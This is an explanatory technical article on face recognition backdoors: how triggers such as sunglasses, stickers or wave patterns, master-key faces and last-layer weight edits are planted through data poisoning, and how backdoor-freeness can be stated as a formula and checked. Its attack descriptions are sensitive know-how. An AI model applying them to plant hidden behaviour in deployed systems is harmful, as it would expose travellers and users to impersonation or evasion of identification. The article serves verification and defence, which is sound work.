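# Defining and checking backdoor-freeness in face recognition systems

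## How a face recognition system works and what a backdoor in it is

A face recognition system compares images of faces and decides whether they show the same person. People use these systems to unlock phones and laptops, airports use them at automated border gates, and police forces use them to search photograph collections. The systems are built on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts on example images. Nobody can tell from these weights what the network will do with every possible image, so someone who helps make a network can hide behaviour in it.

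A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a face recognition system. The system recognises faces normally until a secret signal, such as a certain pair of glasses, appears in the image, and then it misidentifies the person. A buyer who wants assurance that a system has no backdoor needs an exact definition of a backdoor and a method that could show the system has none. The definition and the method both depend on how the system gets from a photograph to a decision.

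### From photograph to decision

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built and attacked twenty face recognition systems with a typical layout of three neural networks in sequence, plus ordinary image processing and a comparison step. Suppose a camera at a border gate photographs a traveller. The first network, the detector, finds the face and returns a box around it and the positions of five landmarks (eyes, nose, corners of the mouth). An alignment step then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes are always at the same two points in the picture, which removes differences in pose unrelated to identity.

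The second network, used for anti-spoofing, estimates whether a live person is in front of the camera or someone is holding up a printed photo or a video. The system rejects anything that looks like a spoof. If a face passes, the third network converts a 112 by 112 pixel image of it into a face embedding, which is a list of 512 numbers. The network is trained so that embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart.

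What remains is arithmetic. At enrolment, when the traveller first registered, the system stored an embedding $e$. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of the new photograph $x$. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(f(x), e) = \frac{f(x)\cdot e}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in a 512-dimensional space. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles. The system accepts the traveller if

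$$\cos(f(x), e) \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the match threshold, a number that the system's designer fixes after training. With two numbers per face instead of 512, an enrolled embedding of (0.8, 0.6) and a new one of (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.96. A stranger at (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0 with the enrolled face. Any threshold between 0 and 0.96 separates the two cases.

### Two error rates and one threshold

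Scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlap in practice, so every threshold produces mistakes. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that it wrongly rejects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of these systems, measures the false non-match rate by collecting N pairs of photos, each pair showing one person, and dividing the number of scores below the threshold by N.

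Suppose a system compares 1,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 10,000 pairs of photos of different people. At a threshold of 0.5, 20 of the same-person pairs score too low to pass, and 10 of the different-person pairs score high enough to pass. The false non-match rate is 20/1,000, or 2%, and the false match rate is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.6 might reduce the wrong acceptances from 10 to 1 but increase the wrong rejections from 20 to 50. Neither rate means much without the other and the threshold, so NIST (2020) writes both as functions of the threshold. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes an algorithm that ranked 112th among more than 350 on border photographs. With the threshold set for one false match in a million comparisons, it wrongly rejected 1.08% of same-person pairs.

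The gate performs one-to-one verification: the traveller presents a passport, and the system compares the face with that one identity. In one-to-many search, nobody states an identity, and the system compares the face with everyone enrolled, a collection called the gallery. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that takes part in the NIST tests, reports that the largest gallery in them has 12 million identities. A false match rate of one in a million, acceptable at a gate, would produce about twelve wrong candidates per search of that gallery. If the comparisons were independent, limiting the chance of any false match in a search to 1% would require a rate of about one in 1.2 billion.

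For this reason NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) uses separate error rates for searches, which depend on both the threshold and the number of people enrolled. It also distinguishes identification, where the threshold is above zero, from investigation, where it is zero and the system returns its best candidates for a person to review. An attacker at the gate needs a disguised face to clear the threshold, but in an investigation the face only has to reach the candidate list or push the right person off it.

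### People the network never saw in training

The simplest face recogniser is a classifier with a fixed list of people. The network produces one score for each person on the list, and the system picks the person with the highest score. Researchers call this the closed-set case. It suits an office with fifty employees, but someone has to retrain the network when a new employee joins.

Most deployed systems are open-set, meaning they must handle people who are not in the training data. Embeddings make this possible because the system only has to store one more list of numbers to enroll a new person. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on reconstructing faces from stored embeddings, names Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud Vision among the commercial platforms that work this way.

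The two designs are trained in similar ways. As Le Roux and colleagues describe it, the developer adds a temporary last layer to the embedding network, with one direction in the 512-dimensional space for each person in the training set. Training moves each image's embedding towards its own person's direction and away from all the others, and the embedding must be closer to its own person's direction by a set margin. The developer then discards the last layer and keeps the embeddings, which also separate people who were not in the training set.

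This matters for backdoors because much of the research on them used fixed-list classifiers, where an attack has an obvious target among the names the classifier can output. An embedding network contains no names. The person an attacker wants to impersonate may enrol years after training ended, and a definition based only on output labels cannot refer to that person.

### Backdoor, trigger and target identity

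A trigger is a change to the input, or a feature of it, that activates a backdoor. It can be a small patch in a corner of the image, a faint pattern across the whole image, or an object that someone wears. In an impersonation attack, the trigger makes the system accept a face as that of another person, called the target identity. An evasion attack only keeps the system from identifying the person correctly.

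Unnervik (2024), in *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, uses the example of two people from a research dataset, Mrs Balk and Mr Atkinson. His system measures distance instead of similarity and accepts a pair of photographs when the distance between them is below 0.25. An ordinary photograph of Mrs Balk is far from Mr Atkinson's. Adding a small checkerboard to the lower right corner of her photograph reduces its distance to his to below 0.25 and makes its distance to her own unaltered photograph large. In a clean model, one with no planted backdoor, the checkerboard would barely change either distance.

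The attack success rate says how reliably this happens. Take $N$ faces of people other than the target, add the trigger to each to get $x'_1, \dots, x'_N$, and count how many the system accepts as the target, whose enrolled embedding is $e_t$:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\cos(f(x'_i), e_t) \ge \tau\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The success rate is a false match rate measured with the trigger present, so it should be compared with the ordinary false match rate at the same threshold. A success rate of 0.1% is no evidence of a backdoor if the system falsely matches one in a thousand pairs of strangers without the trigger.

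A backdoor's measured success rate also depends on whether one tests a single network or the whole system. Le Roux and colleagues count pairs of different people who both carry the trigger, because in their main scenario an accomplice enrols while wearing it. In one of their systems, a backdoored embedding network matched 97.8% of such pairs. But the detector found 99.0% of the triggered faces, and the anti-spoofing network, which was clean, let through only 20.5% of those. The product of the three figures, 19.8%, is the success rate for the whole system.

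### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the model's weights. Poisoning typically means adding the trigger to some training images and labelling them as the target, so that the model learns the backdoor during ordinary training. In one series of tests by Le Roux and colleagues, one poisoned image in 2,000 was enough for a success rate above 99%. Some attackers leave the labels unchanged, which makes the altered images harder to spot. Guo (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Deep Neural Networks*, notes that an attacker can also change the weights directly after training. An attacker who runs the training can influence the weights by changing the training objective.

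The routes open to an attacker depend on their place in the supply chain. A data supplier can only poison the data. A training contractor can also tamper with the training or the resulting network. The operator of a model repository, or anyone able to replace a file in it, can swap a clean network for a backdoored one. Unnervik describes an ordinary case in which one institution gathers faces from the web and labels them automatically, and a second trains a network on them and publishes it. A third, which cannot see what the first two did, downloads the network, runs some performance tests and puts it into service.

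Nobody knows how often attackers exploit this. By 2024 a security firm had found about a hundred models with malicious program code on Hugging Face, a large public repository, but Unnervik knew of no real-world case of a backdoor in the weights themselves. Ordinary security tools can find malicious code but are much worse at detecting slight changes to a few million weights, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

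### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A network without a backdoor can still be fooled by an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets it wrong. The attacker has to find an alteration that works on the existing network. Unnervik contrasts this with a backdoor, where the attacker chooses the trigger freely and then changes the network to respond to it. This freedom makes backdoors attractive in practice, because the attacker can choose a trigger that a guard would not find suspicious, such as a headband or a plain pair of glasses.

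From the outside the two can look the same. Researchers have made glasses that work as adversarial examples and glasses that work as triggers. Le Roux and colleagues also tested a mask pattern that its designers had optimised against clean networks. On a clean embedding network that had played no part in the optimisation, the pattern produced matches between 97.1% of pairs of different people who carried it, almost exactly the rate of the planted backdoor above. What separates the cases is their history, and someone who receives only the finished network cannot inspect that. (Whether a definition should care about history at all is a question for later.)

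Ordinary errors can occur without either kind of attacker. A system can mistake one identical twin for the other, or match a blurred photo to the wrong person. Such errors may be systematic, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks how both error rates vary with age, sex and race. But they depend on particular faces and conditions, so nobody can turn them on and off or pass them to a stranger, as they could with a backdoor trigger such as a pair of glasses.

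### Why a good test score settles little

An attacker has every reason to keep the network accurate, since a backdoored model that performs badly will find no users. Guo makes this a formal requirement of a successful attack: on clean test images, the backdoored model and a clean one should have about the same accuracy. Poisoned training tends to deliver this without special effort, because it minimises a sum of two terms,

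$$\sum_{\text{clean images}} L\big(f(x_j), y_j\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned images}} L\big(f(x'_j), y'_j\big),$$

where $L$ measures how wrong the network's answer is for an image with label $y_j$ or, if poisoned, $y'_j$. The trigger marks off the second group from the first, so a large network can satisfy both terms with hardly any conflict. An accuracy test then measures only the first.

The tester could add patches to the test images to try to find the trigger. One of the triggers that Le Roux and colleagues used was a random coloured square of 15 by 15 pixels, and there are about 10<sup>1625</sup> different squares of that size. Networks also respond to near copies of a trigger, which makes the search somewhat easier, but trying squares at random is still hopeless.

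In their measurements, the backdoor barely changed the standard accuracy score. A clean version of MobileFaceNet, a small embedding network, reached 99.6% accuracy on a common test set of face pairs. The backdoored version reached 99.5%, with an attack success rate of 100%. The differences were larger on a stricter test, with the threshold set for one false match in 10,000. The share of genuine pairs that MobileFaceNet wrongly rejected rose from 15.3% to 20.1% after the attack. In a second network, GhostFaceNetV2, that share fell from 30.7% to 26.3% with the same kind of backdoor, perhaps because the attack involved a further round of training. A buyer would need the clean original to notice either change, and could not tell from its direction whether anything was wrong.

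## The attacks on face recognition that a definition has to cover

A small square in the corner of a photograph is a common trigger in research, but other demonstrated backdoors respond to sunglasses, a faint wave pattern, or one person's bare face. Their effects range from letting an attacker impersonate a colleague to hiding someone from a network of street cameras. If a definition leaves out one of these backdoors, a supplier can truthfully certify as backdoor-free a system that contains it.

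### Things worn on the face

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a company that admits staff by their faces instead of by badges. An insider could easily add between a few and a few tens of poisoned images to the training data. One of the triggers in the paper was a pair of sunglasses. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced the attack by digitally adding the sunglasses to photographs. The network classified anyone wearing that pair as the target identity and still recognised people who were not wearing it.

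An attacker at a real door has to wear real glasses, which look different in every photograph. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) report that Chen and colleagues had mixed results with real glasses on a small set of images. Wenger's group ran a larger test. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects, and collected 3,205 images. They then trained three networks to tell the ten people apart. In each training set, a quarter of the images showed people with one of the objects, and these images were labelled as the target.

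| Trigger | Attack success rate across the three networks | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 94–100% | 99–100% |
| Bandana | 98–99% | 94–100% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 96–100% | 90–98% |
| Temporary tattoos (two designs) | 95–99% | 90–99% |
| White tape | 81–98% | 94–98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 58–85% | 63–92% |

Without a backdoor, the networks were 99–100% accurate and chose the target for 10% of the images, as expected with ten people. Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible. That is fair for sunglasses, but with the stickers, two of the three networks lost about a tenth of their accuracy, which a buyer might notice.

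The earrings did worst because of their position. When the researchers digitally moved them onto the face, their success rate in one network rose from 69% to 99%, and moving the sunglasses off the face lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. A definition still has to cover the whole image, because Le Roux and colleagues had complete success with a patch in the bottom right corner. The difference may come from the training, as Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of each network.

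They also tested a weaker attacker, who supplied the images of only 10 of the 75 people in the training set. Sunglasses still worked every time, but the success rate for white tape fell to 68%. Four detection methods of the time largely missed these physical triggers, for reasons explained later with the search methods.

All these networks chose from a fixed list of names. Le Roux and colleagues attacked an open-set system using a beige sticky note that people held up in front of the camera. The success rate was 100% when the note was added digitally. They then photographed ten people holding the real note, nine times over two days. About 70% of the pairs taken on the same day got through the whole system as false matches, but only about 20% of the pairs taken on different days did. They attributed the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. Covering two sides of the note or crossing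 it out defeated the attack.

A physical trigger is therefore a family of pixel patterns, and its success rate is an average over lighting, angle and handling. If a definition counts an object as a trigger when it succeeds more than half the time, the sticky note is a trigger on the same-day figures but not on the others, so the definition has to state the conditions as well as the object.

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) lists earlier backdoors triggered by certain facial expressions or specific lighting rather than by objects. The next attack uses a person as the trigger.

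### The attacker's own face as a master key

In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) trained a verification network to accept one person's face as a match for anybody's. The attacker wears nothing unusual and can impersonate people who enrol long after the training.

Each of the three researchers played the attacker in turn. They used ten photographs of the attacker to plant the backdoor and three others, taken with different cameras and in different light, to test it. They compared each test photograph with one photograph of each of 5,749 people the network had never seen. When 1% of the training pairs were poisoned, a single photograph of the attacker matched between 56% and 79% of these people. At 3%, the range was 85% to 98%, and an attacker with three tries could impersonate about 99% of them. With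 a clean network, the same photographs matched at most 1.8% of the people. Poisoning reduced accuracy on ordinary pairs from 94.5% to between 93.1% and 94.4%.

Unlike the success rate defined earlier, which fixes one target identity and averages over many triggered faces, the success rate here fixes the face and averages over everyone enrolled. A definition that covers only triggers leading to a particular target could miss this attack, because the attacker may not care which account opens.

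A backdoor can also be outside the embedding network. The attacked system compared two embeddings by passing their difference through two further trained layers, rather than by cosine similarity. Guo and colleagues trained only those layers and left the embedding network frozen, so an inspector who examined the embedding network alone would find the same weights as in the clean one.

With a plain cosine comparison, a master key is much harder to make, and simple geometry suggests why. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and $n$ enrolled people have embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ at right angles to one another, as those of strangers roughly are. For the embedding $u$ of any face,

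$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u \cdot e_i)^2 \le 1,$$

because the terms are the squared components of an arrow of length 1. If $u$ matches all $n$ people, every term is at least $\tau^2$, so $n \le 1/\tau^2$. At a match threshold of 0.5, one face could match at most four such people. Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles, so the actual limit is looser. To get far beyond it, though, an attacker would have to push everyone's embeddings closer together, which ruins the network for ordinary use.

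Experiments are consistent with this. Le Roux and colleagues tried to train five modern embedding networks to match a face with a trigger to other people's untriggered faces. The success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and it was highest for the networks that had trained least well. The risk from master keys depends heavily on the system's design, but a definition should still cover them because some systems use trained comparison layers.

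### Backdoors aimed at chosen people

Zehavi and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a network fail only on people the attacker had selected. Any natural photograph of a selected person triggers the error, with nothing added to the image. The researchers edited the weights of the network's last layer, without poisoned data or further training. Developers often retrain the last layer to adapt a public model, so the edit looks like routine work.

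They define two effects. Let $\hat M(x_1, x_2)$ be 1 if the backdoored system declares two images a match and 0 otherwise. The first effect hides a person $c$. For two different images of that person,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat M(x_1, x_2)\big] \approx 0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over such pairs. The second effect merges two people, $c_1$ and $c_2$. If $x_1$ shows one and $x_2$ the other, the same average is close to 1. In both cases the system's answers about everybody else must stay about as accurate as before.

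Hiding is an evasion attack. A watchlist camera no longer finds the person, and the police cannot link sightings of them on different streets. Merging is an impersonation attack that works in both directions, so either person can travel on the other's passport. It can also create a false alibi by making the system place one of them where the other was.

Hiding worked in 97.4% to 99.5% of image pairs, depending on the training data and the test set, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.16 percentage points. The researchers tested merging on dissimilar pairs they had picked, such as Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, whose photographs then matched 98.5% of the time. With randomly chosen people, the average match rate was 94.8% on a standard test set but 67.5% to 77.5% on a harder one, where the system used a stricter match threshold. A statement that a system is free of such backdoors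 therefore means little unless it includes the threshold.

One network can hold several of these backdoors. After the researchers added backdoors to the same model to hide ten celebrities, one after another, each attack still worked at least 96.4% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. Ten independent attackers could have done the same, so finding and removing one backdoor is no evidence that it was the only one.

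The average error rate barely changes under this kind of attack. If a test set has 10,000 people with the same number of image pairs each, and the system never recognises one of them, the false non-match rate rises by 0.01 percentage points. In practice, the hidden person is unlikely to be in the test set at all. A definition therefore has to limit the error rate for each person, including people nobody has tested, and not just the average. But clean systems also recognise some people badly, so a strict limit per person would reject those systems too.

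### A spoof that passes as a live face

The anti-spoofing network can also contain a backdoor. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, poisoned the training data of two such networks so that they would accept one chosen spoof, a particular person's face on a screen, as live. The altered training images still looked like ordinary live faces.

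The chosen spoof passed every time with both networks on one dataset, but only 43% of the time on a second. The attack also needed poisoning rates of 50% to 80%, far above the 1% to 3% of the master key attack, and few attackers control that much of a training set. In two of these three cases, the network's average error on other images stayed level or fell slightly. In the third it rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, although Iwamatsu and colleagues describe this as almost no change.

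An attack on the anti-spoofing network can succeed even when the rest of the system works correctly. The attacker holds up a picture of the victim, the anti-spoofing network accepts it as live, and the embedding network correctly matches it to the victim. The system lets in an impostor, but because every embedding is correct, it would still count as backdoor-free under a definition based only on embeddings and the match threshold.

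### One backdoored network in a complete system

Most studies test one network by itself. Le Roux and colleagues tested which attacks still work in a full system whose other networks are clean. They combined two face detectors, two anti-spoofing networks (AENet and MobileNetV2) and five embedding networks into 20 systems, and ran 15 attack scenarios with at most one backdoored network at a time. Four scenarios targeted the detector, four the anti-spoofing network and six the embedding network. The fifteenth used no backdoor, only the mask pattern described earlier.

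One kind of detector attack made the detector report a face where there was only a pattern. The other let it find the real face but made it misplace the landmarks, so the alignment step tilted the face wrongly. The backdoors barely changed performance on clean images. The detectors' average precision, a standard accuracy score, was 97.8% and 99.0% without a backdoor and between 97.9% and 98.7% with a working one.

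The table gives the main results. "Alone" is the success rate of the backdoored network at its own task, such as passing a spoof as live. "Full system" is the share of pairs of different people, both with the trigger, that passed every stage and matched.

| Backdoored network | Trigger | Alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (false face) | Wave pattern | 93–97% | 68–84% |
| Detector (misplaced landmarks) | Wave pattern | 92–98% | 82–94% with AENet, 1–2% with MobileNetV2 |
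| Anti-spoofing | Wave pattern | 100% | 19–92% |
| Anti-spoofing | Glasses | 100% | 15–68% |
| Anti-spoofing | Small random patch | 100% | 0–9% |
| Anti-spoofing | Optimised patch | 100% | 0–3% |
| Embedding | Wave pattern | 100% | 35–78% |
| Embedding | Small random patch | 100% | 18–21% |
| None | Optimised mask pattern | – | 22–26% |

Every backdoor in the table worked at least 92% of the time in isolation, but that is weak evidence of how well it works in the finished system. The optimised patch failed everywhere, probably because alignment damaged its carefully tuned pixels. The small patch on the embedding network failed mostly at the anti-spoofing stage. An embedding backdoor planted without changing any labels did even worse with the small patch, working at most 9% of the time.

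The false-face attack was the only one to succeed more than two thirds of the time in all 20 systems. It also worked with the pattern printed on paper and held in front of a webcam, succeeding in more than 95% of attempts. The misplaced-landmark attack was stronger with AENet, which accepted almost all the tilted faces as live, but it almost always failed with MobileNetV2, which rejected about 98% of them. In front of a real camera, its effect was intermittent, and the researchers gave no success rate.

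In the rows for the anti-spoofing network, the backdoor can only let faces through, so the false matches must come from the embedding network, which was clean. Clean embedding networks matched between 21% and 97% of the pairs of different people who both carried the wave pattern. Part of this range reflects how loosely each network matches in general. With the small patch, which none of these networks had been trained to respond to, the rate ran from 0.5% to about 12%. The rest comes from a weakness to the wave pattern that nobody planted. The attack needed both this accidental backdoor and the planted one in the anti-spoofing network, and checking each network separately for planted behaviour would not reveal how they combine.

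Whether an attack counts as a failure also depends on what the attacker wants. The small patch on the anti-spoofing network scores below 9% in the table because the faces that got through did not match each other, but it got between 40% and 75% of triggered spoofs past the liveness check. An attacker holding a photograph of the victim, as in the attack by Iwamatsu and colleagues, might need nothing more, provided the patch does not stop the photograph from matching the victim.

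Evasion turns the arithmetic around. An impersonator has to get past every stage, so the success rates multiply and each extra stage makes the attack harder. Someone who wants to avoid recognition needs only one stage to fail. If a trigger causes stage $i$ to drop a face with probability $q_i$, given that the face has got that far, the chance of evasion before the comparison is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - q_i).$$

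Detection and anti-spoofing together stopped about 80% of the faces that carried the small patch used to attack the embedding network. The patch is therefore poorly suited to impersonation, but it would hide its wearer about four times out of five in a system that discards suspected spoofs before searching a watchlist. Le Roux and colleagues did not study evasion, though they note that others have made general object detectors miss objects when a trigger is present.

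Adding a safeguard can weaken one backdoor and strengthen another. In a preliminary test, placing a filter that rejects poor-quality face images before the anti-spoofing stage cut the success rate of the wave pattern on the embedding network from 71% to 30%. However, it raised the success rate of the small patch from 20% to 51%, because the patched faces that passed the filter were more likely to pass as live. A result for one assembled system is therefore weak evidence about another.

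## Writing the absence of a trigger as a formula

A result for one system, trigger or threshold does not reliably hold for another, so a formula for backdoor-freeness has to specify all three. It is easiest to start with a classifier that has a fixed list of people and a trigger that is a small patch, because this case involves few choices.

### A classifier and a patch

Write $N(x)$ for the name that the classifier gives to image $x$. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, fixes a region $R$ of the image, a finite list $V$ of permitted pixel values, a set $A$ of images and a target name $j$. The network has a trigger if

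$$\exists\, v \in V^R \;\; \forall\, x \in A:\quad N(x[R \leftarrow v]) = j.$$

Here $x[R \leftarrow v]$ is the image $x$ with the pattern $v$ written over the region $R$. In words, there is a pattern that makes the classifier answer $j$ for every image in $A$. The network is free of such triggers if the negation holds:

$$\forall\, v \in V^R \;\; \exists\, x \in A:\quad N(x[R \leftarrow v]) \neq j.$$

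The order of the two quantifiers, $\exists$ ("there is") and $\forall$ ("for every"), changes the formula's meaning. In the first formula, one pattern has to work on all the images, just as one pair of glasses has to work for whoever wears it. In the reverse order, each image only needs some pattern of its own. Wurm calls this kind of property universal vulnerability, and it describes adversarial examples rather than backdoors.

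The gap between the two is large in practice. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked five clean classifiers, each trained to recognise 100 people. They digitally added coloured patterns to part of the face and optimised them to make the network misidentify the person. They first optimised a separate pattern for each photograph, then one pattern for each group of 20 photographs.

| Where the pattern goes | Success with a pattern for each photograph | Success with one pattern for 20 photographs |
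|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frame | 98–100% | 2–62% |
| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 91–100% | 0–61% |
| Face mask | 99–100% | 56–91% |

A definition with the quantifiers in the wrong order would condemn all five clean networks.

The negated formula is too easy to satisfy, because a single resistant image is enough. A network with a patch that works on 9,999 faces out of 10,000 would count as free of triggers. *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a finite test set and lets the trigger miss up to $k$ of its images. With 2,000 images and 200 permitted misses, a trigger has to work on at least 90% of the images. If $k$ is too large, however, the property is again about adversarial examples. In a test on handwritten digits, Sun and colleagues used 16 images and permitted 15 misses, so a patch that fooled the network on just one image counted as a trigger.

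*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) states the success rate as a share $\theta$ of a test set and gives an algorithm for checking the property. Its experiments leave out images that the network already assigns to the target. Including them would noticeably inflate the success rate when the network has few names to choose from. For example, if a tenth of the test images show the target, a trigger that fools the network on 80% of the others would score 82%.

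### From names to embeddings

An embedding network outputs no names, so an open-set system needs a different test of success. Let $S(x,t)$ be 1 if the system accepts photograph $x$ as the enrolled person $t$, and 0 otherwise. For an embedding network on its own,

$$S(x,t) = \mathbf{1}\big[\cos(f(x), e_t) \ge \tau\big].$$

For a complete border gate, $S(x,t)$ is 1 only if the detector also finds the face and the anti-spoofing network passes it as live.

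The trigger no longer has to be a patch either. Let $g$ be any operation that turns one photograph into another, such as adding a certain pair of glasses, and let the trigger class $T$ be a set of such operations. Write $D$ for a population of face photographs and $G$ for the people an attacker might want to impersonate. The system is backdoor-free for impersonation, relative to these choices, if

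$$\forall\, g \in T \;\; \forall\, t \in G:\quad \Pr_{x \sim D_{-t}}\big[S(g(x),t) = 1\big] < \theta,$$

where $x \sim D_{-t}$ means a photograph drawn at random from the population, leaving out those of $t$. In words, no transformation in $T$ makes impostors match a target identity with probability $\theta$ or more.

A trigger class can be written in the form Tong and colleagues use for their attacks, $g(x) = x + M\delta$, where $\delta$ is a pattern of colour changes and $M$ is a stencil with ones where the pattern may go and zeros elsewhere. A stencil shaped like an eyeglass frame and a limit on the size of each colour change together define one class, and changing the stencil to the shape of a face mask defines another.

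Enlarging $T$ or $G$, or lowering $\theta$, makes the property harder to satisfy. A proof for a trigger class therefore also covers every subset of that class.

The formula covers only whether a trigger exists, not how hard it is to find. When Tong and colleagues tested the sticker attack on one clean classifier, it succeeded 1% of the time if the attacker knew nothing about the network, and 100% of the time if the attacker knew its design and training data. Leaving out this difficulty is reasonable for backdoors, because whoever plants one already knows the trigger.

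### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has one photograph each of 2,000 impostors, and one enrolled target. The supplier has set the match threshold for a false match rate of 0.1%, and 2 of the 2,000 photographs match the target as they are. The evaluator then adds the most effective pair of glasses in $T$ to every photograph, and 1,860 match. The triggered rate is

$$\frac{1860}{2000} = 0.93.$$

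The model fails with $\theta = 0.90$, where the glasses are a counterexample, but passes with $\theta = 0.95$, where they are not and nothing else in $T$ does better. A certificate that omits $\theta$ is therefore close to meaningless.

Because the 2,000 people are only a sample, the 93% has a margin of error. At 95% confidence it is $1.96\sqrt{0.93 \times 0.07 / 2000}$, or about 1.1 percentage points, which is too small to change either verdict. With 186 matches among 200 people, the margin would be 3.5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 89.5% to 96.5%, and either verdict could be wrong. If the evaluator picked the glasses because they did best on these same faces, the 93% is also somewhat inflated, and the test needs repeating on new faces.

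The baseline for comparison is the ordinary false match rate, which is 0.1% here. The glasses raise the rate to 93%, a factor of 930. The baseline is also the minimum for $\theta$, because a trigger class normally includes the operation of leaving the photograph unchanged, which alone would violate any lower $\theta$.

But a value like 0.90 is lenient. At a gate set for one false match in a million, a trigger that works 1% of the time makes impersonation 10,000 times as likely, and the system still passes. If the attacker gets three independent tries, a trigger that works 40% of the time succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. To keep that probability below 10%, the evaluator would have to set $\theta$ at about 3.5%.

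Low values require more testing. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) explains that the lowest false match rate a test can show is one divided by the number of comparisons. The best rates it cites, around $10^{-9.6}$, would take about four billion comparisons to observe. Similarly, to conclude with 95% confidence that one trigger works less than once in 10,000 times, an evaluator needs about 30,000 impostor photographs without a single match, and has to repeat the test for each additional trigger.

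Lowering $\theta$ also makes more untampered networks fail. Pham and Sun trained a small digit classifier on clean data. For two of the ten digits, they found three-by-three-pixel patches that made the network classify at least 80% of images as that digit. The network therefore fails at $\theta = 0.80$, whether or not a backdoor has to be planted by someone to count as one.

### Evasion, master keys and confused pairs

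For evasion, the failure to prevent is a missed match. Let $p(x)$ be the person whom photograph $x$ shows. The system is backdoor-free for evasion if

$$\forall\, g \in T:\quad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[S(g(x),p(x)) = 0\big] < \theta.$$

For evasion, the baseline is the false non-match rate, which is usually much higher than the false match rate. The clean MobileFaceNet described earlier wrongly rejected 15.3% of genuine pairs at a strict threshold, so it would fail at $\theta = 0.10$ even without a trigger. An evaluator therefore needs separate values of $\theta$ for impersonation and evasion.

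A master key works for one attacker against everybody, so the average has to run over the enrolled people instead of the impostors:

$$\forall\, g \in T \;\; \forall\, a:\quad \Pr_{x \sim a,\; t \sim G_{-a}}\big[S(g(x),t) = 1\big] < \theta.$$

Here $x \sim a$ is a random photograph of person $a$, and $t \sim G_{-a}$ is a random enrolled person other than $a$. The trigger class must include leaving the photograph unchanged, because the attacker in Guo and colleagues' paper wore nothing special. The photograph $x$ must be random because a camera takes a new picture at every attempt. At $\theta = 0.50$, all of the paper's poisoned networks fail and the clean one passes comfortably.

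Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, used nearly the same formula eight years before the first sunglasses attack. They call an input that matches unusually many people a wolf, and work with the success rate of the best one:

$$\text{wolf attack probability} = \max_{w \in \mathcal{A}} \; \operatorname*{average}_{t} \; \Pr\big[w \text{ is accepted as } t\big].$$

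The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains every possible sample, including artificial objects and synthetic images. A system is $\delta$-secure if its wolf attack probability is below $\delta$. The false match rate averages over impostors as well as targets, so a single wolf that matches many targets barely changes it. Wolves can exist in a system that has no backdoor. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) studies artificial faces generated by a neural network to match as many people as possible.

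Inuma and colleagues also proved that a designer can guarantee this property by construction. They replace the fixed match threshold with a separate one for each input, just strict enough that the input matches less than a share $\delta$ of the population. No input can then be a master key, whatever trigger it carries. The proof assumes complete knowledge of how each possible input scores against the population, which a real designer would have to estimate. The method also does not prevent a trigger that leads to a single target.

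The backdoors of Zehavi and colleagues need no transformation at all. Let $M(x,y)$ be 1 if the system matches two photographs. No two people are merged if

$$\forall\, a \neq b:\quad \Pr_{x \sim a,\; y \sim b}\big[M(x,y) = 1\big] < \theta,$$

and nobody is hidden if, for every person $a$, two different photographs of $a$ fail to match with probability below $\theta$. The inequality has to hold for each pair separately, since an average over many people would hide a single merged pair.

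Comparing the embeddings takes little computation once the system has produced them. Obtaining photographs of the people an attacker would choose is much harder. A clean system can also treat identical twins as the same person, so the evaluator has to exempt such pairs or accept that every system fails. The formula should treat $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ as separate cases. Zehavi and colleagues mention an earlier attack on systems that compare a new photograph with the average of several enrolled ones, where the attacker could pass as the victim but not necessarily the reverse.

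### Population, enrolment and system boundary

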